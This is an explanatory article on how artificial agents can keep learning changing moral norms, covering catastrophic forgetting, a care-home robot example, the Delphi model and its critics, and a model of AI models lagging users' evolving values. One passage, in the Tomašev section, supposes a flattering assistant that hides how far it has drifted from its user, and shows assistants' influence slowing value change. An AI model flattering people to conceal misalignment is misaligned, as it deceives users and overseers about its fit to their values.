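# Continual learning of moral norms by artificial agents

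## What does it mean for an artificial agent to keep learning moral norms?

Continual learning of moral norms is the problem of keeping an artificial agent's judgements about right and wrong up to date as the standards behind them change. A norm is a community's shared standard for whether an action is required, allowed or forbidden in a given context. Communities add, reverse and drop norms, and make exceptions to them. An agent that learned its norms only once will keep applying the old ones until someone updates it.

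A moral-judgement model takes a described action or situation and returns a moral verdict. Developers generally train such a model once, on a fixed corpus of examples. In continual learning, a model instead learns from material that arrives in stages, without retraining on everything from the start. The definition in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) also requires new learning to add to what came before and not overwrite it. This is hard enough in practice that companies tend to retrain the whole network periodically on all their data, despite the cost.

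### Why a network loses old lessons

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and different lessons largely share the same weights. Training on a new task moves the weights towards values that suit it, and probably away from those that suited the old task. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen in 1989, and Roger Ratcliff in 1990, showed that simple networks lost the old material drastically after only a little training on the new. McCloskey and Cohen called the loss "catastrophic" because it was so much worse than anything seen in people. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the damage would be mild, because many small adjustments would mostly cancel out. The network does have room for both tasks, since, as van de Ven and colleagues point out, it learns both if their examples are mixed together.

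Forgetting is the fall in performance on earlier material after training on later material. The information may still be in the model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, trained language models on sequences of text-classification tasks, then retrained only the output layer, the last step that turns the model's internal state into an answer. If the original training had included rehearsing old examples or imitating the older model's outputs, this closed 96–99% of the gap to a model trained on all the tasks together. After plain training on one task after another, it closed about three quarters of the gap. This is encouraging for repairing a model, but less so once it is deployed, because the people around it see only its answers.

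Freezing a model's weights prevents forgetting, but it also stops the model from learning. Researchers call the ability to retain old performance "stability" and the ability to learn new material "plasticity", and improving one tends to reduce the other. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) call the failure to learn new material "intransigence" and note that methods that forget less usually show more of it.

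A model can also lose plasticity when nothing restrains its weights. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation. After each round, they measured how efficiently a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, which was not among the eight. Models of every size eventually got worse at learning it. The two smallest declined after the first round, and an 83-million-parameter model declined only after the seventh. These are small models, and although the decline began later in larger ones, the delay grew less than proportionally with size.

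### Norms, and a robot in a care home

None of those experiments concerned norms. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a context, provided that enough members of a community follow the instruction and demand that each other follow it. This demand separates norms from preferences and habits. Many people put milk in their coffee without requiring it of each other, but they do require each other to stand in line to order it. Values such as fairness or dignity differ from norms because they cover many actions across many contexts. Much of the evidence is about preferences, etiquette or arbitrary rules, and a method that keeps up with what users like does not necessarily keep up with what a community requires of its members.

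Take a robot that carries meals and linen round a care home. The staff teach it to knock before entering a resident's room. Some weeks later they teach it to enter at once when an alarm sounds. Later still, the home changes its knocking rule. An update is any change to what an agent treats as a norm, and this short history has room for four kinds:

- Addition: the robot had no norm about doors, and now it has one.
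- Exception: the alarm lesson narrows the knocking norm without cancelling it. On a quiet afternoon the robot should still knock.
- Reversal: suppose the home finds that knocking frightens some residents, forbids it, and has the robot signal with a soft light instead.
- Repeal: suppose, alternatively, that the home simply drops the rule. Knocking becomes optional.

Legal theorists needed similar distinctions well before robot designers did. *Norm Modifications in Defeasible Logic*, by Governatori, Palmirani and colleagues, models how one legal provision changes another, using rules that hold unless a contrary rule defeats them. An exception, which the paper calls derogation, takes two new rules. One repeats the old rule's conditions, adds a further condition and gives a new result. The other has the same longer list of conditions and only blocks the old result. The paper's example is a tax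 rate of 30% across Italy and 25% for residents of Emilia-Romagna. A reversal is a substitution, which keeps the conditions and changes the result. Annulment, the paper's nearest equivalent to repeal, replaces the old rule with an empty one. Strictly, though, annulment cancels a provision from the beginning, whereas the care home's repeal runs only from the day of the decision.

An older formal approach, AGM, starts from belief revision, the theory of how a reasoner should give up and adopt beliefs. *Normative Change*, a survey chapter, describes AGM as the first formal model of normative change. According to the chapter, AGM is better suited to working out which rules are valid, while methods that rewrite the rules themselves are better suited to showing how a rule's effects are blocked or enabled.

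Under the two-rule treatment of exceptions, the robot has one rule that suspends knocking during an alarm and another that requires it to enter at once. When the home repeals the knocking rule, the first no longer has any effect, but the second still applies. An agent that had stored the alarm lesson only as an exception to the knocking rule would lose both.

### When the old answer should survive

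In standard continual learning experiments, old answers stay correct. A picture of a three still shows a three after the network has learned to recognise eights, so any drop in accuracy on threes is a fault. With norms, an old answer can stop being correct, as the robot's correct verdicts show.

| Latest update | Ordinary visit | Alarm sounding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition: knock before entering | Knocking required | Knocking required |
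| Exception: enter at once on an alarm | Knocking required | Enter at once |
| Reversal: do not knock, use the light | Knocking forbidden | Enter at once |
| Repeal: the knocking rule lapses | Knocking optional | Enter at once |

After the exception, the robot should keep its old answer for ordinary visits but change it for alarms. After the reversal or the repeal, a robot that still insists on knocking is wrong, even though it has remembered the original norm perfectly. Neither of these later updates should change the alarm column. This is called locality, the degree to which an update leaves unrelated judgements unchanged.

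Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*: "Stability should not be confused with immutability". They count a later drop in performance as a failure of stability only if new learning has damaged an ability that is still useful. They also distinguish forgetting from cases where the agent still has the right behaviour but cannot tell when it applies, because the same observation calls for incompatible actions under different objectives. A robot with no microphone would have much the same problem. It would see an identical closed door in both columns of the table, so the two lessons would seem to contradict each other, and protecting it against forgetting would not help.

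Language models raise the issue on a larger scale. In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning for these models, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) observe that when developers repeatedly adjust a model to human values, the target drifts. Training on new facts usually treats old knowledge as factual memory, whereas old values are closer to commitments, which somebody has to decide to keep or abandon. They distinguish alignment forgetting, where behaviour that used to comply gets worse, from alignment conflict, where two norms both apply but cannot both be met, and find that most current methods deal only with forgetting.

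Researchers outside ethics have given some attention to deliberate removal. *Scalable and Order-robust Continual Learning with Additive Parameter Decomposition* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that keeps a small set of weights for each task alongside a shared set. Deleting one task's weights left accuracy on the remaining tasks intact. Repealing a norm must likewise leave other norms intact, but it must also give the agent a new answer. The classifier didn't need one, because the deletion was meant to free capacity by dropping things like discontinued products, which nobody would ask about again. People will still ask the robot whether it should knock, and it has to be able to tell them that knocking is optional.

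### What norm competence requires

Malle and colleagues start from how people hold norms and work out what an artificial agent would need to do the same. The agent has to represent whether an action is prescribed, prohibited or permitted, and how strongly. English has graded terms for this, from "suggested" up to "required" and from "frowned upon" up to "forbidden", and people largely agree on their order. The paper converts these terms to a scale where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 permitted and 1 prescribed. In the home example, reversing the knocking norm moves knocking from 1 to 0, and repealing it moves knocking from 1 to 0.5. The agent also needs to estimate prevalence, the share of the community that actually complies, because a community can keep demanding compliance after it has begun to decline. When norms conflict and every available action breaks one of them, the agent should use the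 strength of each demand to choose the action with the least serious violations in total.

An agent has to activate the norms that fit its context. When Malle and colleagues asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people named were specific to one scene. The researchers leave open whether an agent would first identify its context and then load the norms for it, or whether single features, such as an alarm, would each activate their own norms without an overall judgment about the scene. They suggest making the task easier by keeping the agent to a limited domain, as with a nursing-home robot.

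They are more tentative about how norms are organised. They propose a network whose links record how likely two norms are to become active together, with strong, widely shared norms at the core and weaker ones at the edge. Their preliminary survey data clustered in this way, but they say that little is known about how human norm networks are organised.

An agent could learn norms from explicit instruction, patterns in what people do, the consequences of what they do, and approval or disapproval, but each source has gaps. Explicit instruction is rare and never fully spells out the context. Watching people reveals prescriptions but hardly any prohibitions, because complying with a prohibition usually leaves nothing to see. For example, the robot can learn to knock by watching nurses, but it is unlikely to learn from watching them that it shouldn't read residents' letters. Praise is scarce too,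 since people aren't congratulated for routine behavior like standing in line, and disapproval is rarest in well-behaved communities, which are the best places to train an agent. Trial and error would fill some of the gaps, but it would mean letting a robot experiment on residents.

Malle and colleagues also object that most learning methods available in 2019 taught agents to behave in line with norms without giving them any representation of those norms, so the agents could neither state what they had learned nor recognise when two norms conflicted. They recommend a hybrid approach in which designers supply a starting package of legal, moral and social norms, and the agent then updates it from instruction, observation, social reactions and requests for advice. Some teachers will be bad, and a few will try to corrupt the agent, as users did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Malle and colleagues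 trust the wider community to make up for these teachers, which seems optimistic for a system that thousands of strangers can reach.

All of this is a specification based on conceptual analysis and early survey work, not a description of a working system. It requires the agent to update its norms but does not cover how changing one norm affects the rest of the network, which has to be measured.

### Measuring forgetting and order spread

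Suppose an agent takes T lessons in T stages, lesson j at stage j. Write a(k,j) for its accuracy on lesson j after stage k. The forgetting of lesson j is

a(j,j) − a(T,j),

its accuracy just after the lesson minus its accuracy at the end. The notation follows Chaudhry and colleagues, who themselves prefer to start from the best accuracy the agent ever had on the lesson. In their example, accuracy on one task runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 over four stages. Their version gives a forgetting of 0.3 and the simpler one gives 0.2, because the simpler version ignores the temporary improvement. With only two lessons the versions agree. Many papers report backward transfer instead, which is the same difference with its sign reversed, averaged over all lessons but the last.

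Order spread is the difference in final performance between agents given the same lessons in different orders. For a single lesson it is

(largest final accuracy on the lesson across orders) − (smallest).

Yoon and colleagues introduced this measure as Order-normalized Performance Disparity. In the example below, which uses invented figures, two copies of the care-home robot take the knocking and alarm lessons in opposite orders. Each lesson's test covers only that lesson's situations.

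| Order of lessons | Test | Accuracy just after its own lesson | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knocking, then alarm | Knocking | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Knocking, then alarm | Alarm | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Alarm, then knocking | Alarm | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Alarm, then knocking | Knocking | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Forgetting is 0.95 − 0.65 = 0.30 for knocking in the copy that learned knocking first, and 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 for the alarm lesson in the other copy. It is zero by definition for the last lesson in any order. The order spreads are 0.85 − 0.65 = 0.20 for knocking and 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 for the alarm. They differ because spread also depends on how well the robot first learned each lesson, and here it learned the alarm lesson better after knocking than before it. Averaging the two lessons hides most of this difference. Mean final accuracy is 0.775 with knocking first and 0.675 with the alarm first, a gap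 of 0.10, while accuracy on the alarm lesson varies by four times as much.

Both formulas assume that the right answers do not change. If the home reverses its rule and the robot learns the reversal well, its accuracy on the old answers might fall from 0.95 to 0.05. Its forgetting score would then be 0.90, even though it learned the new rule correctly. Any test has to score the robot against the norms in force at the time.

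In experiments, the order in which a model learns tasks can change its results greatly. In one of the image experiments by Yoon and colleagues, a network trained with only a penalty on changing its weights finished with 10.7% accuracy on house-number digits when it learned them first of three datasets, and 88.4% when it learned them last. Chen and colleagues compared methods for teaching a language model a long series of text-classification tasks. Simple sequential training averaged 34.48 in one order and 55.79 in another. A method that confines each task's changes to a separate part of the model's weight space differed by only 1.7 points between the same two orders, though its results depended more on order when the tasks were more varied.

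Besides overwriting, the order of tasks can affect how well a model learns and retains them. *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* (2026) tests all 24 orders of four traffic-motion prediction tasks. Order accounted for between 65% and 91% of the differences in backward transfer and in error on the task being learned. Nearly all of that effect came from which task was first, because models that started with the smallest task performed poorly at the start.

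An agent is order-robust if it has a small order spread on lessons whose order carries no information. The order of the knocking and alarm lessons carries none as long as each lesson states its own context. The order does matter for a rule and its later reversal, because the robot should follow whichever one the home announced last.

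## What does a model trained once on collected moral judgements learn?

The care-home robot can follow the latest announcement only if it has a record of the order in which announcements were made. Most moral-judgement models are trained once on a fixed corpus and have no such record. The best-known example is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Visitors typed in a situation and Delphi returned a short verdict. For example, it rated helping a friend as good and helping a friend spread fake news as bad.

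### The Commonsense Norm Bank

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe how they trained the model Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a fixed corpus of 1.67 million examples pooled from five existing datasets. The judgements came from crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks. Where the original datasets report the workers' demographics, most workers were educated, white and American.

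| Source | Contents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Rules of thumb about situations from Reddit, an advice column and short stories | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | Short stories, each with a moral and an immoral action | 144,000 |
| Scruples | Pairs of actions, with a choice of the less ethical one | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Frames | Social media posts, with labels for offensiveness | 28,242 |
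| ETHICS | Short scenarios on which people rarely disagree | 20,948 |

The corpus is narrower than its total number of examples suggests. Social Chemistry supplies 87% of the examples but contains only about 292,000 rules of thumb, so there are roughly five examples for every rule. Each rule joins a judgement, such as "it's rude", to an action, such as "running the blender at 5am". Jiang and colleagues made several examples from each rule by rephrasing it as a question and by adding or leaving out the surrounding situation.

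Delphi answers in two main formats. In the free-form format, it takes a situation and returns a label (good, bad or discretionary, meaning that the choice is up to the person) with a short phrase such as "it's rude". In the yes/no format, it agrees or disagrees with a claim. The researchers created false claims by reversing the judgement in a rule. For example, the expected answer to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" is "no, it is kind". A third format, which compares two actions, was a minor part of the project.

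Delphi started from T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion weights. Three of the Delphi researchers and a colleague had already trained T5-11B further on common-sense questions, producing a model called Unicorn. This helps because many moral verdicts depend on ordinary facts; judging whether to let a child touch a socket with a coin requires knowing about electricity. Jiang and colleagues then trained Unicorn on the Norm Bank for about four passes, which took 72 hours.

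### How well it predicts people's verdicts

The first comparison was with GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. In a later revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations by hand, starting from simple actions and adding context that might change the verdict. Delphi was right on 88.7% of them, against 72.6% for GPT-3 with 30 worked examples to copy. (Oddly, GPT-3 did slightly better with three examples, at 75.4%.)

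Delphi scored 92.8% on ordinary Norm Bank items it had not seen. GPT-3 scored 82.8% with 30 examples and 60.2% with none. The 60.2% isn't quite comparable with the other two scores, because it matches the average accuracy of GPT-3's labels, while they match averages of human ratings of written answers. Using labels for both models would widen the gap between them.

The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), adds two newer models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which scored 79.4% and 79.5% without examples. GPT-4 did worse than the much weaker GPT-3 did with 30 examples, which suggests that the test partly measures knowledge of the Norm Bank's conventions. Delphi's learning curve also suggests this. A smaller version reached 86.9% after training on 0.1% of the data, about 1,400 examples, and training on all of the data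 raised its score only to 93.2%.

More recently, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) used four open-weight models to label 2,024 yes/no items from the Norm Bank without human verdicts. The method searches for a set of true/false labels that do not contradict each other and that the model can easily predict from one another. For every model, these labels agreed with the crowdworkers at least 81% of the time, about as often as the same model did after training on human labels. All four models came out in 2024, so today's best would probably do better. However, the source datasets have been public for years, so some of the test items may have been in the models' training text.

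If a language model can already give most of these verdicts before anyone teaches it morality, it must have learned them from its pretraining text. That text is also a fixed corpus, and it is much harder to tell whose norms it contains or what period they come from.

Delphi's scoring also hides one kind of update. Delphi's accuracy was 80.4% when Jiang and colleagues kept the three free-form labels apart, and 93.5% when they counted "good" and "discretionary" as the same answer. They merged the two because the line between them is often unclear. But when a rule requiring an action is repealed, the action moves from "good" to "discretionary". The merged score would count a model as correct even if it still called knocking good after the care home had made it optional.

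### What the training objective keeps

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, write out the quantity that this kind of training minimises. For N examples, each a situation s with a verdict j, it is

−[log p(j₁ | s₁) + log p(j₂ | s₂) + … + log p(j_N | s_N)],

where p(j | s) is the probability that the model gives to verdict j after reading situation s. The total grows whenever the model gives a low probability to the verdict that a crowdworker actually chose.

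Suppose that one situation appears 100 times, with 60 verdicts of "rude" and 40 of "fine". Its contribution is

−60 log p(rude) − 40 log p(fine),

which is smallest when p(rude) is 0.6 and p(fine) is 0.4. For a single situation, then, perfect training would keep the proportions of the verdicts and nothing else. (In practice the model also carries verdicts over to similar situations, which is the reason for training it.) The sum is the same in any order, so it cannot express the fact that the last 40 verdicts replaced the first 60. A network's results can still depend on the order in which it meets the examples, but only as a side effect of how training works.

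Suppose staff at two care homes are asked whether it is rude to enter a resident's room without knocking. At the first home, 60 staff call it rude in the spring. The home drops its knocking rule in June, and 40 staff call it fine in the autumn. At the second home, the rule never changes, but 40 of the 100 staff have always thought it silly. Both homes produce 60 verdicts of "rude" and 40 of "fine", although entering without knocking is now fine at the first and still rude at the second. A model that gives its most likely verdict will answer "rude" for both. Changing its answer for the first home would take another 21 autumn verdicts of "fine".

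This is why such a model cannot tell a repealed norm from a minority view. The real data are similarly ambiguous. When Jiang and colleagues later collected more judgements, they kept conflicting answers to the same question to reflect the variety of opinion. Any conflicts caused by a change in the norm would have looked the same.

Details other than the date can also be missing. If the corpus doesn't record the community, the model gives verdicts from a hospital next door, where nurses enter without knocking, as much weight as the home's own. If it doesn't record authority, a visitor's opinion counts as much as the manager's decision. The robot also needs the reason for a verdict to apply it to new cases. If the home forbade knocking because the noise frightens residents, the robot shouldn't ring a handbell either, but if the home was only protecting fresh paint on the doors, a bell would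 be fine. Some systems therefore store reasons alongside their verdicts.

Part of this loss was avoidable. Every item in Moral Stories includes the norm at stake and the consequences of each action, and Social Chemistry has labels for legality and cultural pressure, but Delphi's training used none of these. A collector could also have kept the dates of Reddit posts.

Exceptions are easier, because the condition can be part of the description. Delphi classified speaking loudly in a library as rude, but as okay if the library was on fire. On the hand-written situations, adding context moved its verdicts in the same direction as people's every time, and by the right amount 74.5% of the time. So a model like this could well learn that an alarm changes the rule about doors. It can't detect a reversal or repeal, because the description of the robot at the door is the same before and after the decision.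 The person asking could add that the home has dropped the rule, but someone who already knows that has little need to ask the model.

Preference optimisation, a further training stage for many current models, can make disagreement harder to recover. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) explain why in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. In the standard formulation, the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(βr) and rescales, where r is the answer's reward and β is larger when training lets the model move further from its starting point. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.2, the favoured answer ends up with a probability of 88% at β = 10 and over 99% at β = 30. An answer preferred by only a slight majority of the people giving feedback can therefore become nearly the only one the model gives.

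Dierking and colleagues also trained three models to take one side on everyday questions about cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. The models soon took that side by default and got worse at answering from the other side, even when explicitly told to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer belonged to it. Further training on recognition alone restored much of this ability. The study tested cultural values rather than moral verdicts, but a robot with the same problem might fail to follow an instruction like "answer as the home would have done before June".

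### Culture, time and the corrections to Delphi

Jiang and colleagues say in the journal version that Delphi learned the morality of part of the population of the United States in the twenty-first century. Delphi also learned something about norms in other places. It called a greeting kiss on the cheek normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it also called eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

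Delphi's developers call it a "neural snapshot of its training data" and warn against relying on data that may be obsolete. The journal version of their paper adds that morality is "neither monolithic nor static". Neither version records when people gave their judgements or tests whether Delphi's answers had gone out of date.

Missing context does not explain all of Delphi's mistakes. It labelled drum practice acceptable at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30, and it labelled genocide acceptable "if it creates jobs". Visitors to the website found many more mistakes. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. People also got it to produce racist and sexist statements. A disclaimer appeared within days, followed by terms that users had to accept before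 asking anything.

The developers then picked 78,131 of visitors' questions, many about gender, race or religion, and had at least three annotators check each of Delphi's answers. This gave 200,000 new examples. They trained a new version, Delphi+, on these and the Norm Bank, using the same set-up as before.

To measure bias, they generated 8,094 statements that a particular group of people has a particular human right, and counted how often the model disagreed. The rate fell from 1.30% to 0.68%, with almost no change in accuracy on the Norm Bank. On religion, disagreements rose from one to two out of 456 statements. The correction worked, but it reused the whole original corpus, so it was closer to the periodic retraining that companies already do than to continual learning.

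A second attempt, DelphiHYBRID, added explicit rules. It splits a situation into parts, rewords it, and collects Delphi's verdict on each version. It adds verdicts from rules based on ten moral principles, such as "do not kill", and looks for the largest set of verdicts with the fewest contradictions. The majority within that set decides the answer. This method raised accuracy by 3.7 points on difficult questions from the website but lowered it by 2.0 points on the Norm Bank.

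In principle, someone could edit one of these rules without retraining anything. But a rule has a third of the weight of Delphi's verdict on the whole situation, so a new rule against knocking might well be outweighed by the old verdict. Jiang and colleagues did not test what happens when a rule changes.

### The case against learning ethics from verdicts

Talat and colleagues think it is a mistake to train models on collected moral judgements, because even a perfect model could only imitate one population at one time. They also argue that an average of opinions is no substitute for ethics. Averaging many guesses at the weight of an ox works because the ox has a true weight, but moral questions have no such measurement to check against, and the majority can be wrong. Their example is prejudice against Roma people, which is the majority view in some parts of Europe. A model trained on opinions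 there could learn that prejudice.

They also object to what the Norm Bank counts as moral. Delphi labelled drinking soy milk with a soy allergy as bad, which is medical advice. It answered "you shouldn't" both for drinking coffee while pregnant and for drinking coffee as a Mormon. Jiang and colleagues included such material on purpose, citing psychologists who see no coherent line between moral and conventional norms. That position is reasonable, but it means that a Norm Bank score partly measures etiquette and common prudence.

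The objection most relevant to continual learning concerns how norms change. Talat and colleagues point out that societies came to reject slavery, and to accept gay people, because some people argued against the prevailing view. A list of verdicts records the outcome of such arguments at one moment. People cannot continue these arguments through the model, because they cannot ask it for its reasons or hold it responsible, and the crowdworkers have no say in how it uses their answers.

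In reply, Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi is descriptive, meaning that it reports that people think abandoning babies is bad without asserting that it is. They accept that common practice can be harmful, and give the example of smoking indoors, which was once normal in much of the world. The journal version responds to the suggestion that teaching morality to machines is hopeless by citing evidence from law, anthropology and psychology that people share many moral views. It also says that Delphi is not ready to be an authority on anyone's daily decisions. Talat and colleagues had already rejected the claim that Delphi is only descriptive, arguing that a system that answers "it's wrong" when someone asks about an action is making a moral judgement, whatever its makers intended.

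The reply answers the charge that Delphi's makers claim to have found moral truth, but it seems to make the problem of time worse. "People think this is rude" is a claim about certain people at a certain date, and the description is incomplete unless it specifies both.

The complaint about debate is a strong objection to a public website that gives verdicts on anything. It is weaker against the care-home robot, as long as staff and residents debate knocking among themselves, someone accountable makes the decision, and the robot only has to follow that decision as it changes.

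### Could Delphi have learned a new rule?

Delphi's verdicts come from a particular set of people over a particular period, and its training gives it no way to detect that the people or the times have changed. This is good evidence that the corpus is dated, but Delphi doesn't test whether the trained model can be updated. Delphi+ is a retrained model, so it can't show what a small update would have done to the original.

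Jiang and colleagues came closest to testing this when they gave the finished Delphi small amounts of further training. After training on 100 examples of hateful and harmless posts, it classified new posts with 71.0% accuracy, against 66.5% for Unicorn after the same training. After 100 examples about duties and excuses from ETHICS, it answered every question correctly in 49.6% of groups of related questions, against 24.7% for Unicorn. Delphi could evidently still learn from new examples. But the researchers did not report retesting it on the Norm Bank afterwards, so there is no measure of how much it forgot. The further training also wasn't intended to overturn any of Delphi's existing judgements.

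A proper test would teach the finished model one reversal, such as that knocking is now forbidden at this home, without using the old corpus again. It would then check the new verdict in several wordings, the verdict for an alarm, and a sample of unrelated verdicts about libraries and lawnmowers. Somebody could still run this test on Delphi, because Jiang and colleagues provide the trained model on request and the Norm Bank to researchers who fill in a form. Editing single verdicts inside trained language models has since become a research subject of its own. Even if the edit worked perfectly, the new verdict would have no date either, so the next person to update the model would need another source to learn that it was the later one.

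## What is lost when an agent follows changing norms too slowly or too quickly?

An agent that can update its norms may still do so too slowly or too quickly. If the care-home robot waits for months of consistent evidence before it drops the knocking rule, its knocking will keep frightening residents in the meantime. If it changes the rule whenever a nurse forgets to knock, its behaviour will depend on who is on shift.

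### A user, an assistant and a moving target

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) quantifies what is lost when an agent adapts too slowly, using a mathematical model of people who each have a personal AI assistant. The model tracks the user's values V, the assistant's estimate M of those values, and an environment E, which is the set of values that would currently serve the user best. Each is a point in a 60-dimensional space, and the distance between two points measures how much they differ.

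At each step, M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V, so λ is the assistant's learning rate. The user learns from experience, which moves V towards E at a rate w. The user also picks up values from the assistant, which moves V towards M at a rate α. (The paper's name for α is "alignment strength", but it is really a measure of influence.) For one user, leaving out friends and random variation, the equations are

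dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M).

Suppose that E moves in one direction at a constant speed v. V and M eventually move at speed v too, each a fixed distance behind. Putting dM/dt = v into the second equation gives the gap between user and assistant:

V − M = v/λ.

Putting dV/dt = v into the first equation, and replacing M − V with −v/λ, gives v = −αv/λ + w(E − V). The user's lag is therefore

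E − V = v(α + λ)/(λw),

and the assistant's lag is the sum of the two, v(α + λ + w)/(λw). With the paper's default values of v = 0.002 and w = 0.05, the results are:

| Influence α | Learning rate λ | Gap between user and assistant | User's lag | Assistant's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

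At the default rates, α = λ = 0.1, the user is 40 steps behind, twice as far as they would be without the assistant's influence. If the assistant learns a tenth as fast, the user is 220 steps behind.

The gap between user and assistant does not depend on α. When α is 0.5, M is only 0.02 away from V although the user is 0.24 behind, so comparing the assistant with its user would not reveal the problem. Users in the model rely on the assistant less only when M differs from V, so at λ = 0.01 they would still use it about 82% of the time. Their overall benefit, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit with E, would be 0.48, compared with 0.98 at the default rates. Tomašev and colleagues add that a flattering assistant could hide even the gap between M and V that users would otherwise notice.

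Norms also change abruptly, as when the home announces a new rule. In simulations of 1,000 users with assistants, the researchers moved E suddenly by 0.8 and counted the steps until the average benefit was back to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer as α increased, and much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. The equations explain this. The slow part of the recovery proceeds at a rate s, the smaller solution of

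s² − (α + λ + w)s + λw = 0,

and the remaining distance shrinks by about 63% every 1/s steps. That takes 20 steps for a user whom the assistant does not influence, 46 at the default rates, 128 if α rises to 0.5, and 314 if α stays at 0.1 but λ falls to 0.01.

In a smaller simulation, the researchers moved E by 1.5 after 30 steps and stopped the run at step 150. Users with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while the paper describes those with α = 0.5 as trapped. "Trapped" seems too strong, because the paper also proves that any such system eventually settles, and at the default rates a user with α = 0.5 would have covered about 63% of the distance by step 150.

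The delay can spread to institutions. If E partly follows what people already value, slow users will slow E down as well, to a speed of

v / [1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)],

where κ is how fast institutions respond to public opinion. With κ = 0.05, E would move at half its original speed without the assistant's influence, at a third with the default rates, and at a twelfth with λ = 0.01. This is one route to value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes dominant and very hard to change.

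These results describe a mathematical model, not observations of people. Its chief assumption is that a best set of values exists at every moment and that users do better by approaching it. The model therefore cannot represent a society moving in the wrong direction, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that attachment to older values could protect people while, say, human rights are eroding. The assistant in the model also only adds delay, because it never learns anything about E before the user does. These assumptions help explain why the paper can prove that any influence from the assistant leaves the user worse off under steady drift.

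The formulas also assume a steady trend, but in the simulations E drifts by small steps in random directions, which largely cancel out. A user without an assistant would typically fall only about 0.006 behind such a target, instead of 0.04. The large losses therefore come from missing a long-term trend or a sudden change rather than small movements.

The paper's remedy is an assistant that lowers its influence α and raises its learning rate λ whenever the user is far from E. It needs to do both because, if λ stays low, M remains near the old values and draws the user back once α recovers. This works in simulation, where the program knows the distance to E, but a real assistant would have to guess it.

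### Telling change from noise

These formulas include no penalty for speed because the assistant observes V perfectly. As λ rises, the gap between user and assistant shrinks and the user's lag falls towards v/w, so the best assistant would adopt the user's latest values almost at once. Real assistants have to infer values from what people say and do, and people are inconsistent.

Suppose instead that each observation of V contains a random error with standard deviation σ. M is a moving average of these observations (one that favours the latest, so their order matters), and its typical error is

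√[(v/λ)² + σ²λ/(2 − λ)].

The first term is the error caused by delay, and the second is the noise that averaging has not removed. With v = 0.002 and σ = 0.1, the typical error is 0.20 at λ = 0.01, 0.03 at λ = 0.1, and 0.10 at λ = 1. The best speed depends on how noisy the data from people are.

There is some evidence that people answer the same moral question differently from one time to the next. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not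 recognise them. On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved many trade-offs.

Some of this may be real change. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). When the researchers grouped people by how steady their answers and models were, the two largest groups were 147 people who were steady in both and 153 who were unsteady in both. The steady people came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them, while the unsteady people kept using many features but changed how much weight they gave each.

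A neural network trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers were unsteady than for people whose answers were steady. In three of four tests on the unsteady group, errors also became more common the more questions had passed since training.

Keswani and colleagues point out that whether the network should have kept learning depends on why people changed. Someone who begins to look only at life expectancy may have thought the matter through or may just be tired, and an AI should follow the change only in the first case. The person's choices look the same either way. Giving recent choices more weight suits real changes of mind, but lapses of attention call for discounting inconsistent answers instead. They conclude that systems need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

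Suppose someone gives their settled answer 80% of the time and lapses at random. An agent that copies their latest answer will match their settled view 80% of the time, while one that takes the majority of their last five answers will match it 94% of the time. But if their settled view changes, the second agent will typically need three new answers to catch up.

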